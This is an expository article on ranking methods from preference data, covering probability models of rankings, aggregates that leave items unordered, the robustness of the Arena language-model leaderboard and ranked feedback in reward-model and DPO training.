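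In *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) extended this idea to partial rankings. They asked 432 people to order countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, and to predict how others would answer. Each topic had 36 items, and each question showed five of them. The better of their two methods uses the predictions to correct the ranking of each set of five and then combines the corrected rankings. Its results were closer to the truth than those of four standard voting rules applied to the votes alone, especially for paintings, where few people have the necessary knowledge. Asking people to pick only their top two out of five, and to predict other people's top two, worked about as well as asking for full rankings.

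The design of the questions limits what this shows about partial rankings in general. Every set contained items exactly six places apart in the true order, such as those in places 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25. The first item was therefore compared only with those in places 7, 13, 19, 25 and 31, and the comparison graph falls into six separate parts. The parts can be combined only because the researchers used the true order to spread each set across the whole range. Even perfect answers would sort the items into six tiers of six and leave the order within each tier to chance. This limit applies equally to all the methods, so the comparison between them is still fair, but an analyst who does not already know the true order could not choose the sets this way.

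Hosseini and colleagues also fitted a Mallows mixture with a shared centre to the answers, and estimated that fewer than 20% of participants were experts. In such a mixture even the non-experts lean slightly towards the truth, so ordinary voting would recover the order given enough votes. Predictions are essential only when the majority leans the wrong way, which a shared centre rules out. If the mixture describes these participants well, the main benefit of the predictions is therefore to reduce the number of people needed.

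### Allowing for a wrong model

An analyst who does not know where the conflict comes from may prefer a method that does not depend on the answer. CoarsenRank, the method of Pan and colleagues, keeps the Plackett-Luce model but assumes that the reports only approximately follow it. Instead of fitting the model to the exact reports, it considers all datasets whose distribution is within some distance of the observed one. If that distance has an exponential prior with mean 1/a, the result is approximately the ordinary posterior with each ranking's likelihood raised to the power

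a / (a + K).

With a = 100 and 100 evaluators, the power is 1/2, so the reports count as 50 reports. With 10,000 evaluators they count as about 99, and the total never exceeds 100 however many people report. The analyst's certainty about the scores therefore stops growing, which is sensible if a larger sample would only repeat the same error in the model.

Without a prior, raising the whole likelihood to a power does not change which scores maximise it. The method gives any prior more influence and widens the range of plausible scores, but it does not separate groups or identify unreliable evaluators.

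Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, do not use a score model. Their maximum score method chooses the order that maximizes the number of comparisons it agrees with minus the number it contradicts. For reports without ties, this is the Kemeny ranking. They prove that it approaches the true order as evaluators are added, provided that there are enough comparisons of each pair and every evaluator is more likely than not to put the better of any two items first. That probability may vary by evaluator and by pair. The result therefore covers evaluators who are barely better than chance, but not a group with opposite tastes.

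The method was tested on artificial data with 100 items and 10,000 evaluators. The table shows the percentage of pairs in the wrong order. The score model is Bradley-Terry for pairs and Plackett-Luce for lists of three to five items.

| How the reports arise | Score model | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, each right with a random probability of 55% to 95% | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Pairs, harder to judge when the items are far apart in quality | 8.7 | 1.7 |
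| Pairs from a Bradley-Terry model | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Lists, with ten times more noise for the better half of the items | 20.4 | 8.9 |
| Lists, where bad items sometimes jump to the top | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Lists from a Plackett-Luce model | 2.4 | 5.8 |

When the score models are correct, Zhang and Chen's method has 1.7 times the error of Bradley-Terry and 2.4 times that of Plackett-Luce, although Zhang and Chen describe it as only slightly inferior. When the score models are incorrect, they do much worse than Zhang and Chen's method.

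The first row is also a weaker test of differences between evaluators than it seems. Each evaluator compares only one pair, and their probability of being right is drawn independently, so the data have the same distribution as if every comparison were right 75% of the time. This is Condorcet's model, in which the Kemeny ranking is the maximum likelihood estimate. The score model fails there because it assumes that distant items are easier to tell apart, not because evaluators differ.

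On real data the two approaches agree more. Zhang and Chen used rankings from 5,000 people who each ordered ten of 100 kinds of sushi, and the two aggregate orders differed on about one pair in ten. Plackett-Luce put maguro (tuna) third, while the maximum score method put it eighth because a majority preferred each of the seven kinds above it. Three of those majorities were only 51% to 49%. If the sets of ten had been random, about 45 people would have ranked any given pair, far too few for such a small margin to be meaningful. A rule that counts only the direction of disagreement for neighbouring items can turn a near-tie into a definite order, whereas a score model also uses each item's results against all the others.

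### Which models predict real rankings

One way to choose between probability models is to fit them to some of the evaluators and see how much probability they give to the rankings of the rest. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, did this for Plackett-Luce, Mallows and a contextual model that builds on Ragain and Ugander's earlier ones. At each step, the contextual model chooses item i from the available set S with probability proportional to

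exp(Σ u_ij), with the sum running over all other items j in S,

where u_ij is the effect of j's presence on the appeal of i. To limit the number of parameters, they build these effects from short vectors for each item.

The table gives the average of minus the logarithm of the probability of a held-out ranking, so lower values are better.

| Data | Plackett-Luce | Contextual model | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
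| Ten kinds of sushi | 14.24 | 13.47 | 22.23 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 7.59 | 11.65 |
| Dublin West election | 6.36 | 5.86 | 7.21 |
| Meath election | 8.46 | 7.56 | 11.85 |

A model that made all orderings of ten items equally probable would score log 10! = 15.10 on the sushi data. Compared with that model, Plackett-Luce makes a typical held-out ranking 2.4 times as probable, and the contextual model makes it 5.1 times as probable. These gains are modest given that there are 3.6 million possible orderings. People's tastes in sushi differ so much that a model whose sampled rankings were nearly identical would describe them very badly, even if it identified the most popular order.

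The Mallows result reflects the fitting method more than the model. The Mallows model with θ = 0 gives equal probabilities, so a properly fitted version should not do much worse than 15.10 on thousands of similar rankings. Seshadri and colleagues chose the centre with a fast approximate method, and they note that the model did worse than equal probabilities "at least fit this way". Their results are therefore weak evidence against a better-fitted Mallows model or a mixture of Mallows models.

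The contextual model's advantage in the elections probably comes from groups of like-minded voters. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop, so the first choice reveals a lot about the second. The contextual model can represent this without dividing voters into parties. It can also come arbitrarily close to the 75% ABC and 25% CBA of the opposed groups, by making B attractive only after A or C has been chosen. Plackett-Luce cannot, because it keeps the odds between B and C the same after someone chooses A. But the contextual model's parameters would not show whether two groups exist or whether everyone chooses in the same unusual way.

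### Which rules come closest to the truth

When there is a true order, the most probable ranking does not always have the smallest expected distance from it. *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error* (de Weerdt, Gerding and Stein, 2016) gives an example in which one person reports A above B without error and nobody has ranked C. ABC, ACB and CAB fit equally well, so the Kemeny rule cannot choose between them. But ACB is one reversal from each of the others, while ABC and CAB are two reversals apart. The expected distance from the true order is therefore 2/3 for ACB and 1 for ABC or CAB.

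The same three orders tie when Ruth reports ABC and Sam reports CAB, and ACB again has the smallest expected error. The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce fits also gave ACB. A compromise between conflicting reports can thus be a good estimate even if it is no more likely than the alternatives to be exactly right.

de Weerdt and colleagues then simulated 5 to 50 evaluators of six items. Each comparison was right two times in three, and each evaluator left out any given item with probability 70%. The Kemeny ranking had about half a reversed pair more than the order with the smallest expected error. Copeland's rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat in a majority of comparisons, did clearly better than Kemeny and sometimes matched the best possible result. The pattern was similar for real people's rankings from an experiment known as Dots, although a Mallows model did not generate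 those. Zhang and Chen did not include Copeland's rule in their comparison, so their results leave open whether the maximum score method would beat it.

Most rules improved when de Weerdt and colleagues repeatedly swapped neighbouring items whenever more people preferred the lower one. They prove that each such swap reduces the expected error under Condorcet's error model. Finding the order with the smallest expected error is much harder, since even calculating the expected error of a single order can require counting all full rankings that fit the reports. For a few conflicting partial rankings of a long list, Copeland's rule followed by these swaps approximates that order with little computation, but it returns only an order, with no measure of how sharp the aggregate should be.

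## Aggregates that leave some items unordered

A complete ranking puts every item above or below every other, however little the votes favour that order. An analyst can instead order only the pairs for which the evidence is clear and leave the rest unordered.

Suppose 20 people rank three answers. Nine report ABC, seven BAC, two ACB, one BCA and one CAB. A is above B in 12 of these rankings and above C in 18, and B is above C in 17. The Kemeny method, Borda's rule and the Bradley-Terry model all return ABC. That order doesn't show that A leads B by only 12 votes to 8.

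One reason to leave A and B unordered is lack of data, which more votes would fix. If the population were evenly split, about half of all samples of 20 people would be at least as lopsided as 12 to 8, so the true majority could easily favour B. Another reason is disagreement, which would remain however many people voted. Even if exactly 60% of the population prefers A, putting A first overrules the other 40%.

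### Ordering a pair only if enough people agree

*Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts the items into tiers and counts two items as ordered only if they are in different tiers. The analyst sets a limit q, from 0 to just under one half, on the share of evaluators that any comparison may overrule. The selective ranking is the tiered ranking that orders the most pairs within this limit.

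To find it, the algorithm takes every ordered pair of items i and j and counts how many of the K evaluators put i level with or above j. If the count exceeds qK, it draws an arrow from i to j, because placing j in a higher tier than i would overrule too many people. Two items go into the same tier if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other items. The remaining arrows give the order of the tiers.

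With 20 people and q = 0.2, the limit is four people. Twelve put A above B and eight put B above A, so arrows run in both directions and A and B share a tier. Only two people put C above A and three put C above B, so no arrow leaves C, and it goes in the tier below. The result is the same for any q from 0.15 to just under 0.4. From 0.4 upwards the order is A, B, C, and below 0.15 all three items share one tier.

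Tiers sometimes fail to show an agreement among the voters. At q = 0.1, putting A above C would overrule only two people, which is within the limit. But the votes don't separate B from A or C at that level, so B has to share a tier with both, which puts A and C in the same tier.

*Label Ranking with Abstention* (2011) instead sets a threshold on a model's probabilities. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, this orders two items only if their scores differ by more than some amount. Such comparisons cannot form a cycle, but they depend on the model being right.

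The selective method treats a missing vote as if the person had ranked the two items equally, which adds to the count in both directions. Any comparison it makes therefore holds whatever the missing votes turn out to be, but with sparse data it orders almost no items. For Ruth, Sam and Vera, every permitted q puts all six answers in one tier, because for each rival of D, two of the three people never compared it with D. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method impractical when each person compares only a few of many items.

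Adding a new item can merge existing tiers but cannot reverse their order. Adding a near-copy of an answer therefore cannot move that answer from below a rival to above it, although this can happen under Plackett-Luce.

They tested the method on five sets of preferences. The table gives the results for the largest useful q, just under one half.

| Data | Items | People | Tiers | Pairs left unordered | Items in the top tier |
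|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 7 | 100 | 4 | 28.6% | 1 |
| *Survivor* | 39 | 6 | 5 | 42.5% | 1 |
| US law schools | 20 | 5 | 15 | 4.2% | 2 |
| Computer science rankings | 175 | 5 | 3 | 95.5% | 1 |
| Sushi | 10 | 5,000 | 10 | 0% | 1 |

The sushi data give a complete order only when q reaches 0.48, so at least one comparison in that order contradicts the preferences of nearly half the people. The Kemeny and Borda orders do not show this disagreement.

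When the researchers dropped or flipped 10% of the individual preferences, none of the selective comparisons reversed. Dropping preferences reversed an average of 29.5% of the pairs in the Kemeny order of the law schools. These results favour the selective method because a pair that moves into a shared tier does not count as reversed. The computer science rankings also had very few comparisons that could have reversed.

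### Letting items share a rank

Bradley-Terry scores are almost never exactly equal, so the model gives nearly every item its own rank, even when the votes can't separate the items. In *Learning when to rank*, Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025) allow several items to share a score and look for the most probable grouping. Their prior gives equal probability to every number of ranks from 1 to m, then to every list of group sizes with that number of ranks, and then to every assignment of items to those groups. With m = 3 items, a ranking that ties A and B for first place above C has a prior probability of 1/18, as does the order ABC.

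The choice between these two then depends on the votes and on the prior for the scores. The standard prior is equivalent to giving each score one win and one loss against an average item. It contributes a factor of at most 1/4 for each separate score, so an extra score must improve the fit enough to offset that factor.

For the 20 rankings, separate scores for A and B make the 60 pairwise outcomes 1.7 times as probable as a shared score does. But the prior makes the extra score 4.6 times less probable, so the shared rank wins by a factor of 2.8. With 200 people voting in the same proportions, separate ranks would win by a factor of more than 30. (Both figures treat the three comparisons from each person as independent, which exaggerates the evidence.)

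A shared rank therefore means that one score describes the votes more compactly than two, not that A and B are equally good. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley found that shared ranks are often the better description when data are sparse. In a network of hiring between US computer science departments, they found a small elite group whose members could not be meaningfully separated using the data, and little upward movement between groups.

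### Assuming that no complete order exists

Jiang and Nicholls (2024) argue in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* that some pairs have no order to discover. In a university department, the head can direct both the deputy head and the academic administrator, but neither of them manages the other, so more data would not reveal which ranks higher.

In the simplest such model, the true ranking is a partial order, and each evaluator reports a randomly chosen full ordering consistent with it. The most likely partial order then contains exactly the comparisons on which every report agrees. A single mistaken report can remove a comparison from the result, so Jiang and Nicholls let each report deviate from the chosen ordering according to a Mallows model. They applied the method to the order in which bishops appear as witnesses in twelfth-century legal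 documents, and it did better than well-known alternatives that assume a complete order.

None of the comparisons in the 20 rankings is unanimous, so under a model without errors the most likely partial order is empty, leaving every pair unordered. A model with errors can use a partial order that places A and B above C but leaves A and B unordered. Each person then starts from ABC or BAC with equal probability and deviates from it. At the best-fitting φ of 0.22, the rankings are 3.3 times as probable under this model as under an ordinary Mallows model with centre ABC and its own best-fitting φ of 0.34.

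With 200 people and the same proportions, this factor would be about 160,000, but that would not prove that A and B are incomparable. The ordinary Mallows model predicts that 75% of people will put A above B, because it uses the same φ for every pair. The partial-order model predicts 50%. The actual share is 60%, which a Bradley-Terry model could match but neither of these models can. The votes are strong evidence against equal error rates for neighbouring items, and an analyst who compared only these two models would mistake that for evidence that A and B have no order.

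When an aggregate leaves two items unordered, one can still be more likely than the other to be ranked higher. If A is above C and B is unrelated to both, the possible full orderings are ABC, ACB and BAC. A is above B in two of the three, but an evaluator who saw only A and B would be equally likely to put either first. The model's predictions therefore depend on which items each evaluator saw.

*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) builds the partial order from several hidden features. One item is above another only if it scores higher on all of them. If the features of an answer were accuracy and brevity, an accurate long answer and a less accurate short one would be unordered. With a single feature, the model reduces to Plackett-Luce. The model also lets groups of evaluators have different but related partial orders, much as mixtures do for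 complete orders. Li and colleagues report better predictions than existing models on sound preferences and on records of actions by language-model agents. Exact calculation is feasible only up to about 40 items, because it requires counting the complete orders consistent with the partial order.

### Giving each item a range of ranks

A confidence set for a rank is a range of positions constructed to contain the item's true rank with a stated probability, such as 95%. The construction starts from the differences between scores. If the whole confidence interval for s_i − s_j is above zero, the analyst certifies that i is above j. Then

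best possible rank of i = 1 + the number of items certified to be above i,

worst possible rank of i = m − the number of items certified to be below i.

If all the intervals contain the true differences, every certified comparison is correct, so every range contains the true rank. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses this argument to obtain ranges for all models at once.

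The analyst has to decide what the 95% coverage applies to. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) explain in *csranks* that a marginal set covers the rank of one item chosen in advance, while simultaneous sets cover the ranks of all items together and are usually wider. Their software can also return a set of items that contains the best one with a given probability.

An item's rank is one plus the number of items that a majority of the population prefers to it. If the population were evenly split on a pair, the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one in the 20 rankings would be 0.0004 for A and C, 0.003 for B and C, and 0.50 for A and B. To keep the total risk of error below 5%, each of the three tests needs a probability of at most 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Only the two pairs that include C meet this threshold, so C has rank 3, and A and B each have the range 1 to 2.

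The table compares these results with those for 200 people whose votes have the same proportions.

| Method | 20 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | ABC | ABC |
| Selective ranking, q = 0.2 | A and B together, then C | A and B together, then C |
| Shared ranks | A and B together, then C | ABC |
| Partial order with Mallows errors | A and B unordered, both above C | A and B unordered, both above C |
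| Confidence sets | A 1–2, B 1–2, C 3 | A 1, B 2, C 3 |

With 20 people, all the methods that can leave items unordered do so for A and B. With 200, shared ranks and confidence sets separate the two because there are now enough votes to establish which one the majority prefers. The selective ranking still leaves them unordered because 40% of people disagree with the majority.

Confidence sets are reliable only if their standard errors are accurate. Treating the pairs from each ranking as independent can make the standard errors too small, and the analyst then declares more pairs of items ordered than the data support.

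### How Arena ranks language models

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has used visitors' votes to rank language models since 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. LMArena's open-source leaderboard code fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, a vote for a model counts as two wins for it, and a tie counts as one win for each model.

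Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several later changes. Since July 2025, the fit has given less weight to common kinds of battle, so that new or retired models with few votes are not at a disadvantage. This weighting widens the confidence intervals, which are now calculated with a formula instead of by repeatedly resampling the votes. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats. It found that visitors favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same organisation had made the model used earlier in the conversation. The Bradley-Terry fit now includes a term for each bias.

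Each model has a raw rank, which is its position by score, and a rank spread. Arena defines the best rank in the spread as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above this model's lower end.

Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule can tie models whose score intervals don't overlap. Suppose A's interval is 1500 to 1510, B's is 1480 to 1490 and C's is 1470 to 1520. A's rank spread is 1 to 2 and B's is 2 to 3. Both include 2, so A and B are tied, even though A's entire interval is above B's. The score intervals are therefore better for comparing two models.

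Even intervals for individual scores are a rough guide, because each describes only one model. If two scores have independent errors of equal size, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors of a single score, whereas an interval for the difference would exclude zero at 2.8. But a leaderboard contains so many pairs that some will separate by chance. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) therefore uses simultaneous intervals for the differences, and also lets each model's score depend on the prompt. With about 55,000 Arena votes, the estimated order of five models changed with prompt length, and the ranges of ranks widened for long prompts until several of the models could no longer be ordered.

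Requiring a guarantee to cover every pair can make each comparison much harder to certify. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how many forged votes a comparison could contain and still hold at a chosen confidence level. In the 2024 data, which has 5,868 direct battles between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o's lead tolerates 53 forged votes if the analyst considers only that pair. If the guarantee has to cover all 16,512 ordered pairs of the 129 models, the tolerance is −1, so the method does not certify the comparison even if every vote is honest. People also check leaderboards repeatedly while votes accumulate, which makes them more likely to see a false lead by chance. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) constructs ranges that remain valid however often someone checks.

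### How few votes change the top place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking model to confirm the change. The search may have missed smaller sets.

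Removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large influence because, in the Bradley-Terry model, a vote pulls on a score in proportion to how unexpected it is. A loss with a predicted probability of 10% pulls nine times as hard as a win with a predicted probability of 90%.

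The table also gives results for ranks based on confidence intervals, which allow several models to share first place. For these ranks, the top group counts as changed if any model joins or leaves it.

| Data (human votes) | Votes | Removed to change the top model | Removed to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
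| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

MT-bench, which uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, was by far the most robust. The problem also occurs in sports, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed which team ranked first.

Removing votes at random had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Dropping 1% at random shifts the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error, so a lead that disappears in 23% of trials is only roughly 0.07 standard errors. The two GPT-4 versions were practically level, and any reasonable confidence set would have left them unordered.

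The two-vote result is therefore a strong argument against reading the raw order literally, but a weaker argument against the scores. The results for top groups are harder to dismiss because those ranks already allow for sampling error. Grouping models moves the sharp boundary from first place to the edge of the group, and a few votes can still move a model across it. In Search Arena, changing the top group took fewer votes than changing the leader.

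*Study*, a February 2026 article by MIT News, quotes the researchers and an outside computer scientist, but not the platform. The platform's nearest thing to a reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, predates the article and answers a different critique. In it, LMArena argued that when a developer submits the same model twice, the two scores differ by no more than their confidence intervals allow. That argument would also apply to the two-vote result, but not to the changes in the top groups. Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are and choosing prompts that separate the models better. Arena says in its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, that it publishes its code but only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can repeat such tests only on the released votes.

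### When a decision needs a single winner

An election has to fill the seat, and a company usually wants one model for a given job. Kadekodi and colleagues accept that elections cannot end in a partial order, but they prove that if a majority prefers one item to each of the others, the selective ranking puts that item alone in the top tier once q is large enough. The smallest such q, which is 0.4 for the 20 rankings, measures how much dissent the choice overrides. If no such item exists, the top tier contains at least two items for every permitted q. Kadekodi and colleagues suggest treating this as a sign that the group needs to deliberate further.

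If there is no time for that, the decision-maker can choose within the top tier by other criteria, such as price or speed. Without such criteria, the item with the highest score is still the best guess.

How much a wrong guess matters depends on why the pair was left unordered. If many votes show that two models have almost equal scores, choosing the wrong one does little harm on average. If there are few votes, the true difference may be large, and it may be worth collecting more before choosing. If the pair is unordered because people want different things, more votes won't help, but a single winner may not be necessary. A company can offer both models, or send each kind of prompt to the model that people prefer for it.

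## Ranked human feedback in the training of language models

Developers can use people's comparisons to train language models as well as to rank finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators (usually called annotators in this field) compare a model's answers, and a probability model of rankings converts the comparisons into scores. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers more often. Its behaviour therefore depends on both the order of the scores and the gaps between them.

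### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry model. If an annotator prefers answer i to answer j, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

−log P(i above j) = log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))).

Minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood, except that the network computes the scores instead of storing a separate number for each item.

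A second stage trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Chen and colleagues explain, the ideal result gives answer i a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × w_i^(1/β),

where β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, so that A has twice the weight of B. If β = 1, training doubles the odds of A over B. If β = 0.1, one of the values that Chen and colleagues use, training multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A two-thirds majority can therefore become near-certainty in the trained model, even if the reward model's own probabilities are correct.

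Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above gives each answer's score in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

s_i = β log(trained probability of i / starting probability of i) + a constant for the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so the constant cancels. Developers can then put these scores into the loss and train the language model on the comparisons directly.

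Both methods use the ranking model in the loss, but they do not fit a separate score for each item. Often only one person or a few people judge the answers to each prompt, and nobody compares answers to different prompts, so the comparison graph splits into thousands of unconnected parts. The network links these parts through features that the answers share. If Ruth prefers the shorter of two recipes and Vera prefers the shorter of two poems, training may raise the scores of short answers to prompts that neither has seen. The comparisons therefore need to overlap in features rather than items, and the result is reliable only to the extent that brevity has the same value in a recipe as in a poem.

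Labeling each pair only once also means that few labels contradict each other. A network flexible enough to fit all of them can keep reducing the loss by moving the scores further apart, as happens when Ford's condition fails. The penalty in DPO does not prevent this, because the loss for one comparison approaches zero as the probability of the rejected answer approaches zero, whatever the value of β. The sharpness of the trained model then depends partly on when the developers stop training.

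### Pairs or whole lists

For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split the rankings into pairs. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such splitting as one of two ways to use rankings. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, but by the earlier calculation for equally good items, these pairs contain only about as much information as 11 independent comparisons.

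The other way is to use the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the whole list. For a ranking that puts i₁ first, i₂ second and so on down to i_k, the loss is

Σ [log(e^(s_{i_r}) + … + e^(s_{i_k})) − s_{i_r}], with r running from 1 to k − 1.

This also works for DPO, because the constant cancels at every choice.

The two losses change the scores differently. Suppose a network gives four answers equal scores and then trains on Ruth's ranking ABCD. The table shows how strongly each loss raises or lowers each score while the scores are still equal.

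| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Plackett-Luce list | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

The pair loss treats the top and bottom of the list symmetrically, but the list loss at first moves D the most, because D has lost three choices while A has won only one.

Longer lists contain more information, but how much they help depends on how one counts the work. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, study an algorithm that repeatedly chooses k answers for someone to rank. They assume that the true scores are weighted sums of f known features and that the rankings follow a Plackett-Luce model. After T rankings, the average gap in true score between the best answer and the one the system picks is at most roughly

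f / √(Tk),

plus a term that shrinks faster as T grows. Since Tk is the total number of answers people read, this bound is the same for 1,000 pairs as for 250 lists of eight. The proof therefore shows that longer lists reduce the number of rankings needed, but not the amount of reading. Longer lists might still do better than this, because the lower limit that Lee and colleagues prove, f / (k√T), falls faster as k grows.

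The faster-shrinking term can be very large. With five features, lists of four and the smallest range of scores the theorem allows, it falls below the main term only after about 16 million rankings for the pair loss and a trillion for the list loss, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lee and colleagues' simulations are more informative about realistic amounts of data. With five features, longer lists helped within 200 rankings. For lists of up to five, the final gap was 0.02 with the pair loss and 0.04 with the list loss. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to approximations in how the list version chooses which answers to rank, so it is not evidence that pairs make better use of a given ranking.

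A fairer test fits both losses to the same kind of rankings. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) did this with simulated robot arms in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. A vision-language model ranked three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing its task, and a reward model learned from either the whole rankings or all the pairs in them. Averaged over three tasks and three list lengths, the robots succeeded in 52% of trials with the list loss and 54% with the pair loss. The largest difference in favour of the list loss was 26% against 7%, on a button-pressing task with five images per list, but it was not significant after correction for the number of tests. With only five runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

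Katkuri and colleagues also cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that the list loss uses large amounts of data more efficiently. That agrees with Khetan and Oh's finding that equally weighted pairs waste some information. However, the choice of items seems to matter more than the loss. In a small test with one ranking of three images at a time, choosing images from different stages of the task raised the robots' success rate from 27% to 93%.

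*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared the losses on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers to each prompt. It also corrupted the training rankings to see which loss was more robust. The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, on uncorrupted test rankings. The small model has 0.6 billion parameters and the large one has 8 billion.

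| Training rankings | Small, pairs | Small, lists | Large, pairs | Large, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every ranking | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| A worse answer moved to first place in every ranking | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.039 | 0.103 |

On uncorrupted data, training on lists instead of pairs raised the share of pairs that the large model ordered correctly from about 66% to 68%, but made the small model slightly worse. The pair version was trained on comparisons of a chosen answer with a rejected one, apparently not on all six pairs in each list, so part of the difference may come from the lists containing more information. In a second experiment, a reward model ranked answers that the language model generated during training. Ranking four answers instead of two did not consistently help, perhaps because the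 reward model made more mistakes among similar answers.

Neither these experiments nor those of Katkuri and colleagues or Lee and colleagues used new rankings from people. People may find it hard to rank nine answers carefully and may be less consistent than a reward model, which could favour either loss.

Wu and colleagues propose a more cautious version of the list loss. It gives weight 1 − ρ to the observed ranking and weight ρ to the ranking that the current scores make least probable, which is always the reverse of the current order. With two answers and ρ = 0.05, the loss is lowest when the preferred answer has probability 95%, even if every annotator prefers it. The method therefore limits sharpness directly. When every training ranking had the wrong answer on top, the method raised τ from 0.103 to 0.146 for the large model, and on uncorrupted data it lowered τ from 0.362 to 0.347.

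### Near-certain preferences

Limiting sharpness also addresses a problem with preferences close to 0 or 1, where a small change in one probability can cause a large change in another. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.99, B beats C with probability 0.01, and nobody has compared A with C. In the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so the odds of A over C are 99 × 1/99 = 1, and the probability is 0.50. If the first probability rises to 0.995, the odds of A over B become 199:1, and the probability that A beats C rises to 0.67.

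Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that this happens in any model that calculates pair probabilities from score differences in the usual way. For Bradley-Terry, the rate at which P(A above C) changes with P(A above B) simplifies to

P(A above C) × P(C above A) / [P(A above B) × P(B above A)].

With probabilities of 0.50 and 0.99, the rate is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. If A beat B with probability 0.9 rather than 0.99, the rate could not exceed 2.8.

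Win probabilities of 0.99 and 0.995 are hard to tell apart, because in 1,000 comparisons they differ by only ten losses versus five, which could easily arise by chance. A thousand comparisons of A with B and another thousand of B with C therefore determine the order of A and C only about as precisely as 20 direct comparisons would.

Xu and Kankanhalli also prove a theorem that seems to favour longer lists. For Bradley-Terry, they plot every combination of P(A above B) and P(B above C) as a point in a square, and P(A above C) changes more than twice as fast as P(A above B) in 7.4% of it. For Plackett-Luce with three or more items, they consider how fast the probability of one whole ranking changes with the probability of another, and the corresponding area is less than 4.2% of a square. They conclude that models of longer rankings are more robust.

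That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The probabilities of two different rankings cannot add up to more than one, so half of the second square is impossible, and the limit is 8.3% of the possible half. More importantly, the theorem compares the probability of a pair with the probability of a whole list. Plackett-Luce gives every pair its Bradley-Terry probability, so 0.50 and 0.67 are the same in both models. Longer lists can help for a different reason: an annotator who ranks A, B and C together compares A with C directly.

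To see whether trained language models behave the same way, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second was preferred to the third, and included no comparisons between the first and third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's learned preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps occurred where the theory does not predict them, perhaps because the model already had preferences among the animals or because training did not reach the best fit.

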